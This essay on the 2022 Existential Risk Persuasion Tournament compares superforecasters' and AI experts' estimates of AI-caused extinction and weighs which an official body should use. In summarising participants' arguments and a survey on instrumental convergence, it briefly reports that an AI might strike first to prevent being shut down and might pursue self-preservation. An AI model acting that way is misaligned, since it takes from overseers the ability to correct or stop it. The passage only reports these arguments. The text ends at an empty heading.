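# Superforecasters or AI experts: whose estimate of AI extinction risk should an official body use?

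## Two kinds of authority about the future, before 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people forecast and how accurate they are, asked superforecasters and AI experts how likely artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters, who had top accuracy scores in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on politics and economics, gave a median answer of 0.38%. The AI experts, who took part because they knew about AI or its risks, gave a median of 3%. The two groups had four months to argue in this exercise, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views.

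A government department, regulator or international panel that wants to publish an estimate of this risk has to deal with that eightfold gap by adopting one group's figure, combining the two with a formula, or printing both. Each option implies a judgement about whom to believe. That judgement is difficult because the superforecasters have scored records only on other subjects, while the AI experts know this subject but mostly have no scored record.

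### What the percentage counts, and what it is for

In the XPT, AI extinction means that AI causes human extinction or reduces the world's population below 5,000. AI catastrophe means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity (roughly 800 million people at today's population) within five years. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and also a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers.

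Catastrophe, existential catastrophe and extinction overlap only partly. A war that kills a billion people, after which the survivors rebuild, is a catastrophe but not an existential one. A permanent collapse that leaves fifty million subsistence farmers is existential but is not extinction. A population that dwindled slowly enough could even go extinct without meeting the five-year test for a catastrophe. Comparing one person's figure for existential catastrophe with another's for extinction therefore means comparing answers to different questions, and the literature makes this easy to do. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published claims and found that some concerned lesser disasters than extinction, while others left the severity unspecified.

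Officials want such numbers partly to rank risks. Beard and colleagues argue that nobody can set priorities among hazards, or trade one off against another, without quantities. Officials also need the numbers to decide how much to spend. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, give the example of reinforcing a skyscraper against a major earthquake, a decision that depends above all on how likely such an earthquake is. Without some view of likelihood, they argue, a government could spend without limit on unpleasant surprises. A regulator might also set a maximum acceptable risk in its rules. If it accepted at most a 1% chance of extinction this century (an invented figure), an estimate of 0.38% would fall within the limit and one of 3% would exceed it.

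The public and the officials' own colleagues also have to understand the estimate, and words convey probabilities poorly. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes an example from the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. The US joint chiefs of staff put its chance of success at about 30% and told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he allegedly took to mean something better. Since 2015, American intelligence analysts have had a seven-step scale that ties phrases to ranges of probability. Its lowest step, "Remote", would cover both 0.38% and 3%.

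The choice between the two estimates matters most when an official body has to rank AI against pandemics or nuclear war, or judge its risk against a threshold. Either estimate would justify serious spending, provided that spending can reduce the risk. If the risk is spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, 3% comes to about 1 in 2,600 a year and 0.38% to about 1 in 20,000. Mellers and colleagues cite a figure of 1 in 3.5 million for the annual risk of dying in a terrorist attack in the United States between 1970 and 2007. Because extinction kills everyone, even the superforecasters' estimate implies a personal risk more than a hundred times larger.

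### Why knowing a field is not the same as forecasting it

The case against relying on experts' forecasts goes back to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist now at the University of Pennsylvania. From the 1980s he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists whose work touched on politics and economics, and in 2005 he published the results as *Expert Political Judgment*. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did best. In a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said the main finding was overconfidence. Events to which the experts gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time.

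The better experts differed from the worse in how they thought, not in their credentials or access to secrets. Tetlock called the worse group hedgehogs, who applied one big idea everywhere and often spoke of certainties. The better group, the foxes, drew on many sources, doubted themselves, and had modest but real predictive skill. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that experts with a strong need for closure, meaning a dislike of open questions, were especially likely to exaggerate how well they did on longer-range forecasts in their own field.

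Gardner and Tetlock argue that knowledge helps so little because it soon stops improving forecasts. In politics and economics, they put the limit at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*, and say a doctorate adds almost nothing beyond that. Experts can still do things that such a reader cannot. In the Wharton interview, Tetlock credited them with posing insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options. An AI researcher knows how developers train a system, which results surprised the people who built it, and which supposed obstacles have already been overcome. All of this helps with forecasting, but the forecaster still has to turn it into a probability, and most professions never grade their members on that step.

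The popular claim that experts forecast no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees overstates this research. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reads Tetlock's book as showing that experts are bad at forecasting and that other people are worse. Tetlock's volunteers were also anonymous and had nothing to win, so he measured their ordinary performance rather than their best. By contrast, a later study of professionals at work found very good calibration. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) took 2,013 forecasts from intelligence reports, translated words such as "likely" into numbers, and found that the analysts were, if anything, underconfident.

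### Marking a probability

All of these comparisons require a way to score probability forecasts, since a forecast of 70% is never simply right or wrong. The standard measure is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. For a question with two possible outcomes, each outcome is assigned 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and the score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the probabilities the forecaster gave. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, which is the worst possible.

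*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) works through the scoring of a 90% forecast. If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. A 50% forecast scores 0.5 either way. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.42 by saying so and 0.60 by claiming certainty.

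A forecaster's score on a single question is weak evidence of skill, because a good forecaster can be unlucky. Measuring skill requires asking many questions, waiting for the outcomes, and averaging the scores.

### The tournaments and the people who won them

From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence community's research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), funded and ran four yearly tournaments in which university teams competed to produce the most accurate forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin each year. Its thousands of volunteers made forecasts on more than 500 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012.

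After the first year, the project put its top 2% of forecasters, the first superforecasters, in five teams of twelve. In the second year, on questions open for at least a month, their average Brier score was 0.25 for forecasts made in the first week and 0.07 for those made in the last. Mellers and colleagues report scores of 0.40 and 0.16 for ordinary forecasters who also had training and teammates, and 0.46 and 0.26 for people working alone without training.

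Luck cannot explain a lead like that, because lucky forecasters fall back to the average the next year, and the superforecasters as a group did not. Individual rankings were less stable. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next. He also cites a finding that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

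It is harder to say how much of this came from the superforecasters' own ability. Once selected, they also got talented teammates and a flattering title, and in 2014 Tetlock and colleagues still listed as an open question how well they would have done without the title. A good part of the project's success also came from the formula that combined the forecasters' answers, which gave some forecasters more weight and pushed the average towards 0 or 1. The formula added 35% to accuracy, on top of about 10% each from recruiting better forecasters, training them and letting them work together.

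The best-known claim about superforecasters, that they beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30%, comes from this confusion between forecasters and the formula used to combine their forecasts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a 2022 review by the research consultancy Arb, found that the 30% figure belonged to the project's best combining formula, applied to a pool of ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. A simple average of the forecasters' predictions did notably worse than the analysts. When both groups used prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, they performed about equally well. As one commenter on the review pointed out, a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been betting on the rouble, so it is unclear whether the analysts were answering as experts.

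The review found surprisingly few studies that compare forecasters with experts. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%. The reviewers suspected, with 40% confidence, that expertise might matter significantly more in a technical field such as machine learning. So before 2022 there was strong evidence that superforecasters beat other amateurs, but little that they beat specialists in the specialists' own fields.

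The evidence was even thinner for distant dates. IARPA's questions stayed open for 102 days on average in the first two years, and Kokotajlo notes that the organisers picked ones where a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. A question about extinction by 2100 differs from these in both respects. The closest thing to a long-range test was of experts, and its results came out only after the XPT. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. Expertise can evidently improve long-range forecasts on some subjects, but nobody has run the test for AI.

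### A forecast that nobody can mark

None of this works for extinction, because there are no past cases to count. There could not be any, since nobody would be here to look at the record if humanity had died out. Beard and colleagues describe this "anthropic shadow" as a reason to distrust even the reassuring parts of history. Models do not solve the problem. In one dispute over laboratory research on influenza, two groups of scientists used the same simple model to estimate the same pandemic risk, and their probabilities differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

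The date is a second obstacle, since most of the forecasters will be dead by 2100. The third is that extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts, except the few thousand survivors whom the XPT's definition allows. Apart from that case, any comparison made in 2101 will favour the lower forecast, whether or not it was the better estimate in 2022.

Even then, the lower forecast would score only slightly better. If humanity survives, a forecast of 0.38% earns a Brier score of about 0.00003 and a forecast of 3% earns about 0.0018, a negligible difference compared with the scores from the tournaments. Testing probabilities this small takes many cases, and here there is only one. With a hundred independent risks, the chance that none would happen is about 5% if each has a 3% probability and about 68% if each has a 0.38% probability, so a hundred such cases would begin to tell the two groups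 apart.

In March 2022, three months before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for the outcome are hard to find. They proposed asking about nearer events that might give early warning, and using reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. They also listed ten problems that such a tournament would have to solve. The fifth was whom to recruit, and how to combine the skills of superforecasters with those of specialists.

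## The 2022 tournament and its numbers

In the summer of 2021, Karger and Tetlock applied for a grant to run such a tournament. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, interviewed Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, about what prompted it. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, and many people were quoting its table of his personal estimates of the risks to humanity. COVID-19 had then brought out people who claimed to have foreseen a pandemic. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of a large group's views on such risks and found none. The team spent about six months writing definitions, because earlier authors had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction.

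### Who took part

FRI recruited experts by writing to people in universities, companies and think tanks who worked on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons or climate change, and by asking its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Research assistants then judged which applicants were experts and in which fields, and FRI took more specialists in AI than in climate change because more of the questions concerned AI. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts were a convenience sample of people who wanted to spend four months on the exercise, and should not be treated as a cross-section of their fields. FRI recruited the superforecasters from Tetlock's earlier tournaments, through personal invitations and a forum they share.

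The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) consistently reports 169 participants, but its pages give two different splits. Its *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* and a post on the AI results that it wrote with Rose Hadshar both give 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Other FRI pages give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The two posts almost certainly swapped the labels, since the results table in the Hadshar post includes AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, which is impossible if only 80 took part.

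The swap does not change the medians. The small number of AI experts, about 30, matters more to anyone citing them. The 3% figure is the median answer of 29 AI experts, and the 0.38% figure is the median answer of 88 superforecasters. FRI excluded the other fifty or so experts, who worked on other risks, from the 3% figure.

### Four stages of argument

Clancy (2023), an outsider to the tournament, describes its procedure in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, which uses the forecasts to assess whether faster science is worth its dangers. He counts 59 questions, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives 172, presumably because many questions asked about several dates. Every participant had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe. Each also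 received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost by 2024, and could choose to answer more of them.

In June 2022 the participants began by making forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's. FRI then put superforecasters and experts in separate online teams to debate their forecasts. The expert teams mixed fields, so an AI researcher's teammates might include a specialist in pathogens. Next, FRI merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and discussions. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and most spent dozens of hours on the work. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

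Participants argued entirely in writing. One of them, commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, recalled that their team consisted of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and that replies often took more than a week. By then the participant had usually forgotten the details of the question.

FRI asked participants for reasons as well as numbers, and collected more than five million words. Each team also wrote a rationale summarising its members' arguments. On AI, as Hadshar and FRI summarise them, the people with low estimates doubted that deep learning would get far without new breakthroughs. They also thought extinction would be logistically difficult, because millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would gain little from the effort of hunting them down. The people with high estimates replied that progress had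 lately outrun predictions, that an AI might act first to prevent anyone from shutting it down, and that such an attack might need to succeed only once. The low group also expected regulators and operators to keep AI away from critical systems because of the danger, while the high group expected companies to hand over control because it would be so much more efficient.

### Paying for arguments and for accuracy

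FRI paid cash prizes for persuasion to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. For the shorter-run questions, FRI set aside part of its grant to pay bonuses after 2024 and 2030, using a scoring rule that, like the Brier score, favours honest answers.

For the questions about 2050 and 2100, FRI used reciprocal scoring, because a promise of ten dollars for accuracy is little incentive when the payment is decades away. Each participant gave a personal forecast, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. FRI rewarded only the predictions about other people.

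In an invented example, Ann and Ben predict the superforecasters' and experts' median estimates of the risk of AI extinction by 2100. Ann, who believes the risk is 10%, predicts 5% for the superforecasters and 8% for the experts. Ben, who believes it is 0.1%, predicts 0.5% and 4%. The medians turn out to be 0.38% and 3%. If the score is the sum of the squared errors, in percentage points, Ann gets 4.62² + 5² ≈ 46.3 and Ben gets 0.12² + 1² ≈ 1.0. A lower score is better, so Ben earns the reward, even though nobody has learned whose belief about the risk is closer to the truth.

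Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a 2021 blog post, explains why predicting other people's answers can lead to the truth. If everyone expects everyone else to aim for the most accurate answer, that is the natural answer for them to converge on. Much depends on whose answers people have to predict. Karger points out that someone guessing what a random New Yorker thinks about a complicated question may do best to say 50% without thinking any further.

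Reciprocal scoring has some experimental support. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues randomly assigned 1,500 members of the public to three groups of 500 and used questions whose answers would become known. One group had no reward for accuracy, one earned money based on the real outcomes, and one earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The last two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the first. But superforecasters have a good record on short-run questions, so predicting their answers was close to predicting the truth. Nobody has shown that this holds for 2100, and if skilled forecasters share a mistake, reciprocal scoring pays people to predict it.

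The method also had less effect on the headline numbers than FRI's description suggests. Hadshar and FRI call the long-run forecasts "incentivized" and count this as an advantage over ordinary expert surveys. Karger was more exact, telling Rodriguez and Harris that the figures FRI mainly reports are people's own beliefs, which carried no reward. Those figures include the 0.38% and 3% estimates.

### The medians

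The final AI forecasts, as Hadshar and FRI give them, are below. Each ratio is the experts' median divided by the superforecasters'.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI extinction** | | | |
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Ratio | 200 | 37 | 7.9 |
| **AI catastrophe** | | | |
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
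| AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Ratio | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |

Hadshar and FRI put the experts' extinction forecast at around ten times the superforecasters', and Karger also describes a tenfold difference. That figure fits only one cell of this table, extinction by 2100, where it is rounded up from about eight. The ratio for extinction is 37 by 2050 and 200 by 2030, with the superforecasters' 2030 forecast at one in a million and the AI experts' at one in 5,000. For catastrophe by 2100, the ratio is under six.

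In percentage points, the extinction gap instead grows, from 0.02 points for 2030 to 2.6 points for 2100, and the catastrophe gap for 2100 is almost 10 points. Karger advises choosing the measure according to its use. The ratio matters to someone who multiplies the probability of a disaster by the damage it would cause, and the level matters to someone who has set a maximum acceptable risk.

The table also suggests that the two groups differ on extinction by 2100 mainly because they differ on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe at all. Dividing and subtracting medians gives only rough results, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on another. For 2100, extinction is 18% of the catastrophe figure among superforecasters and 25% among AI experts. The chance of a catastrophe therefore accounts for a factor of 5.6 in the eightfold gap, and the chance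 that the catastrophe kills everyone accounts for a factor of only 1.4. For 2050 the two factors are about 7 and 5, so the superforecasters thought an early catastrophe much less likely to kill everyone than the experts did. They also expected the danger to come later, with about 92% of their extinction risk for the century falling after 2050, compared with 63% of the experts'.

An official body's ranking of risks would depend on how severe an outcome it considers, as well as on whose forecasts it uses. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%).

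Experts in other fields were also often more worried than the superforecasters. Nuclear specialists put extinction from nuclear war at about 0.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median estimate for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. For a catastrophe from any cause, the medians were 20% and 9%. But the two groups gave almost the same figure, about 0.004%, for extinction from asteroids, solar flares and other causes outside human control, for which there is a physical record to work from. Karger takes this as evidence that experts do not inflate every small probability.

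FRI also asked several hundred members of the public, recruited through an online survey site, for the probability of AI extinction by 2100. Their median was 2%, between those of the superforecasters and the AI experts. FRI then showed the same people a list of rare events with known probabilities, and their median fell to one in 30 million. When FRI cut the rarest events from the list in a follow-up, several people picked the lowest number still on it. Superforecasters have more practice with probabilities, and most of the AI experts had already thought about the question, so their estimates may shift less than the public's. But as of Karger's interview in 2024, FRI had not run the test on either group. The 200-fold gap for 2030 is between two very small numbers, so it deserves much less trust than the sixfold gap on catastrophe by 2100.

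### The best predictors of other people gave lower risks

FRI found that superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts, and that within each group, people with better scores tended to give lower risk estimates. Hadshar and FRI report the medians for the top fifth of each group, shown here beside the whole group's medians.

| | All superforecasters (88) | Top fifth (16) | All AI experts (29–30) | Top fifth (5) |
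|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.002% | 1.1% | 0.08% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |

The five AI experts with the best reciprocal scores put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, below the median superforecaster's estimate. If reciprocal scores identify better long-range forecasters, this result from within the expert group supports the lower estimate. But five people is a small sample. There is also no evidence that good reciprocal scores go with accuracy over decades, only that they go with accuracy on short-range questions.

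Hadshar and FRI caution that superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group and have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. Their higher scores could therefore reflect how well they know each other rather than how well they predict the future.

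Projection, the tendency to assume that others think as we do, could also explain part of the result. In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range AI forecasts. Anyone who put the risk at 30% and assumed that others' estimates were nearly as high would have scored badly, whatever the truth about AI. But projection cannot explain the whole result. The top scorers' own extinction estimates for 2100 were lower than either of the medians they had to predict, so they must have known that most people were more worried than they were.

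### How far four months of argument moved the numbers

For AI extinction by 2100, the superforecasters began with a private median of 0.5% and ended at 0.38%. The AI experts began at 6% and ended at 3%. Karger gave these figures to Rodriguez and Harris and said that persuasion had little overall effect.

The gap between the two groups' estimates narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the ratio between them fell from 12 to 8. The gap narrowed only because the experts lowered their estimate. The superforecasters also lowered theirs, moving away from the experts who were trying to persuade them. An official body that consulted the AI experts in June 2022 would have published 6%, but if it had consulted them at the end of October, it would have published 3%.

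The experts' forecasts may have changed for reasons other than persuasion. Karger mentions that news of growing attention to AI safety could have reassured them. The change is statistically significant by the usual test only if each person's forecast is independent of the others, but the participants had spent months reading one another's arguments. Many experts also dropped out, which can shift a group's median without anybody changing their mind. A commenter on FRI's announcement quotes dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Karger thinks most of those who left would not have changed their forecasts much anyway. If so, the final medians are representative enough, but the change between June and October is harder to interpret.

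The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reports that few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds on the questions about long-run risk. FRI cannot measure how forecasts changed on the shorter-run questions, because too few people answered the same ones at both the start and the end.

### Supposing that advanced AI arrives by 2070

After the tournament, FRI ran a survey on how the risk would change if very capable AI arrived, a question the tournament had not included. 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts answered. The survey covered two cases. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transform the world to a comparable degree. Transformative AI meant a year in which the world's economic output is more than 15% above its previous record. Hadshar and FRI report these medians, with the same respondents'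 tournament forecasts in the top row.

| Assumption | Extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| AGI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| AGI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The top row differs from the well-known medians because only some participants answered the survey. Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate for 2100 more than quadruples and the experts' triples. Extending the period by another century raises the superforecasters' estimate to 3%, more than thirteen times their estimate in the top row, but barely changes the experts'.

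Taken at face value, these answers mean that the gap comes more from disagreement about whether and when AI transforms the world than from disagreement about what happens afterwards. Answers to another tournament question support this. Karger says the AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The two groups therefore differed roughly tenfold on the chance of an event very like transformative AI. When the survey told them to assume such an event, their extinction estimates for 2100 differed by only a factor of three.

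The jump from 0.225% to 1%, and from 2% to 6%, calls for caution because some of it may come from the survey's different wording. Respondents were asked to assume AGI and then give "the probability of human extinction", with no mention of AI as the cause or of the tournament's threshold of 5,000 people. Read literally, that covers extinction from any cause. The tournament's medians for extinction from any cause by 2100, with no assumption about AI, were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts of all kinds, the same figures as in the survey. Most respondents probably still understood the question to be about AI, given its place in the survey.

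The superforecasters' answers are also hard to reconcile. If AI extinction requires AGI, and AGI by 2070 would bring a 1% risk, then an overall risk of 0.225% implies at most about a 23% chance of AGI by 2070. Yet Karger reports that the same group's median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a list of capabilities, was 2060. Perhaps they thought a system could have all those capabilities and still fall well short of replacing human labour. People who answer this many questions about tiny probabilities may also fail to check their answers against each other.

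### Where both groups would put extra money

In surveys before and after the tournament, FRI asked the participants to divide three resources among the risks: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody yet spends anything on avoiding catastrophes. The three questions, two groups and two surveys produced twelve sets of answers. Hadshar and FRI report that AI received the largest share in eleven of them.

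The exception was the superforecasters' division of the $50 billion after the tournament, which put nuclear weapons first and AI second. Hadshar and FRI suggest that these forecasters thought AI was underfunded at the time but should still get less in total than nuclear risk. This would fit their median forecasts, which rated nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe. A finance ministry with a little more to spend on reducing such risks could therefore have got the same first choice from either group in 2022, despite the eightfold gap. If the ministry had been drawing up the whole budget from nothing, the superforecasters would have put nuclear weapons first, while the experts would have chosen AI.

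## 2023: the case for trusting each group

FRI published its full report on the tournament, more than 700 pages long, in the summer of 2023. Readers and participants argued about it on blogs and in the comments under FRI's posts, and much of the argument was about what qualifies a person to estimate this risk.

### The case for the superforecasters

Karger, who has been a superforecaster, told Rodriguez and Harris that the natural reason to prefer the superforecasters is their measured record, though it covers only short-range forecasts.

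However, forecasters with good records do not always give low estimates. Samotsvety, a small team with excellent results in public forecasting contests, put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe came before sufficiently advanced AI. (A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend.) Only thirteen people contributed to that figure, and a takeover need not kill anyone, so it is a different event from the AI catastrophe to which the XPT superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance. Still, the different wording seems unlikely to explain all of a more than tenfold difference. An official body that preferred forecasters with good records would therefore still have to choose among them.

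Superforecasters also have practice with base rates, meaning how often something has happened in comparable cases. This helps them avoid being swayed by vivid stories, including most stories about the end of the world. Base rates work best where comparable cases exist, as they do for elections and border disputes. For advanced AI, the estimate depends on which cases the forecaster picks. Earlier technologies suggest a tiny risk, since none of them killed everyone, but the history of less capable species living alongside a more capable one suggests a much larger risk. A superforecaster's record doesn't show which comparison is better.

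Another argument for trusting superforecasters is that they lose nothing if the danger turns out to be small, whereas people who study AI risk for a living have careers, friends and funding that depend on others taking the risk seriously. FRI suggested that superforecasters may be less prone to groupthink. But they are a small community too, with a shared forum and a reputation for sobriety to protect. Some also have strong opinions, even with no money at stake. Three told Karger that they would not join the tournament because the experts were simply wrong about these risks, and that they would rather do crossword puzzles or read.

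One critic of the experts argued that whether AI will cause human extinction is partly a geopolitical question. To kill everyone, an AI would have to win some kind of struggle against states and their armies, and knowing how to train a language model is little help in predicting how that struggle would go. The critic would trust an engineer's judgment about the next model, but not about whether an AI could build nanomachines that conquer the planet in a month.

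This is a fair point against the engineer, but it helps the superforecasters less than it seems to. They are not weapons specialists either, and their practice is in forecasting how human governments deal with each other. The logistics of reaching remote villages mainly affect whether a catastrophe goes on to kill everyone, which accounts for little of the gap for 2100. The critic's argument still holds for how governments would respond to a dangerous AI, because their response also affects whether it causes a catastrophe at all.

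### The case for the AI experts

Karger also gave the case for trusting the AI experts. Superforecasters have proved accurate in ordinary times, but if AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier understand it, those are the people to ask. Other commenters added that most adults learn a passable amount about politics from the news, but few had a similar grasp of machine learning in 2022, so outsiders start much further behind the specialists in AI than in politics.

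The account of Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, supports this. He wrote that many of his fellow superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He found this understandable, because anyone who followed AI through headlines would have seen 75 years of exaggeration, with the great breakthrough always about 30 years away. An industry rarely switches from overstating its progress to understating it, but McCluskey thought AI had done so, and he could not get the doubters to look closely enough to see why. His main success was with someone who found it mysterious how an AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect, and the problem began to look solvable. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement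 over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful it would become.

FRI's calculations fit his description. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's model estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computation to train transformative AI. It uses biological benchmarks, such as the human brain, to estimate how much they will need. When FRI kept Cotra's estimate of the computation required but used the superforecasters' forecasts of hardware prices, spending and improvements in efficiency, the model gave roughly a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave a median of 3.75%.

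They may have had good reasons to reject the model. Someone who thinks deep learning needs new breakthroughs will not believe that enough computation produces transformative AI, and Cotra's definition of it does not exactly match the one in FRI's survey. But they expected computation to become cheaper and spending to rise, and the ninefold difference shows that much of their doubt was about whether this would transform the economy. Knowledge of how the systems work ought to help in judging that.

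It is less certain how much of that knowledge the XPT's experts brought to the debates. One participant on the sceptical side found that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with their best critics. McCluskey, who disagreed with the sceptics, saw little sign that either group knew much about the subject that he did not. He wondered whether most of the changes of mind during the tournament came from uninformed people persuading each other.

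Expertise in AI also doesn't guarantee expertise in its dangers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such concepts. It is unclear from the survey whether knowing the arguments would make them more concerned, or whether people read the arguments because they are already worried. Either way, an official body could get quite different estimates from people who build AI systems and people who study how those systems might go wrong.

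### Who the experts were

FRI's 80 experts comprised 32 in AI, 15 who studied long-run risks in general, 12 each in biological and nuclear risk, and 9 in climate change. They included well-published researchers from leading AI laboratories, but also graduate students and think-tank generalists. Only 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year, or about five weeks of full-time work, working directly on causes related to existential risk. So had 11% of the superforecasters, which shows that the two groups overlapped in this experience. The measure would exclude a researcher who spent the year making language models faster, even though that person would know a great deal about AI.

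Critics focused on the share of experts with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The high share is not very surprising, because FRI had trouble finding specialists willing to give up so much time and advertised on blogs, on Twitter and on the movement's own online forum.

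The 42% covers experts in every field, so the share among the 32 AI experts could be higher or lower. Going to a meetup is weak evidence of belonging to a movement, and belonging to a movement doesn't prove that someone is wrong. The 42% would include somebody who studied AI, concluded that it might kill everyone and then looked for like-minded people. A more serious problem is that the attendees' estimates may not be independent. If thirteen out of thirty people formed their view from the same few essays, their agreement is much weaker evidence than thirteen separate judgements.

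People who worry about a risk are also more likely to make a career of studying it. This would push the experts' median up even if no movement existed, and it affects nuclear and biological specialists too. Karger pointed out that selection could also work in the opposite direction, because the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. He was not very concerned about this, because the experts' estimates resembled those in earlier surveys.

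That comparison is less reassuring because the earlier surveys have drawn the same criticism. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts, which runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers, has received money from Effective Altruism Funds and other backers of the movement, and that some researchers suspect this influenced how it framed its questions. Katja Grace, who leads the research, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should cover the question. Her reply justifies running such a survey, but it does not show that the answers are representative. Only about 17% of the researchers invited to the 2022 survey responded, and those who care about AI risk may well have been more likely to do so.

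### Who the superforecasters were

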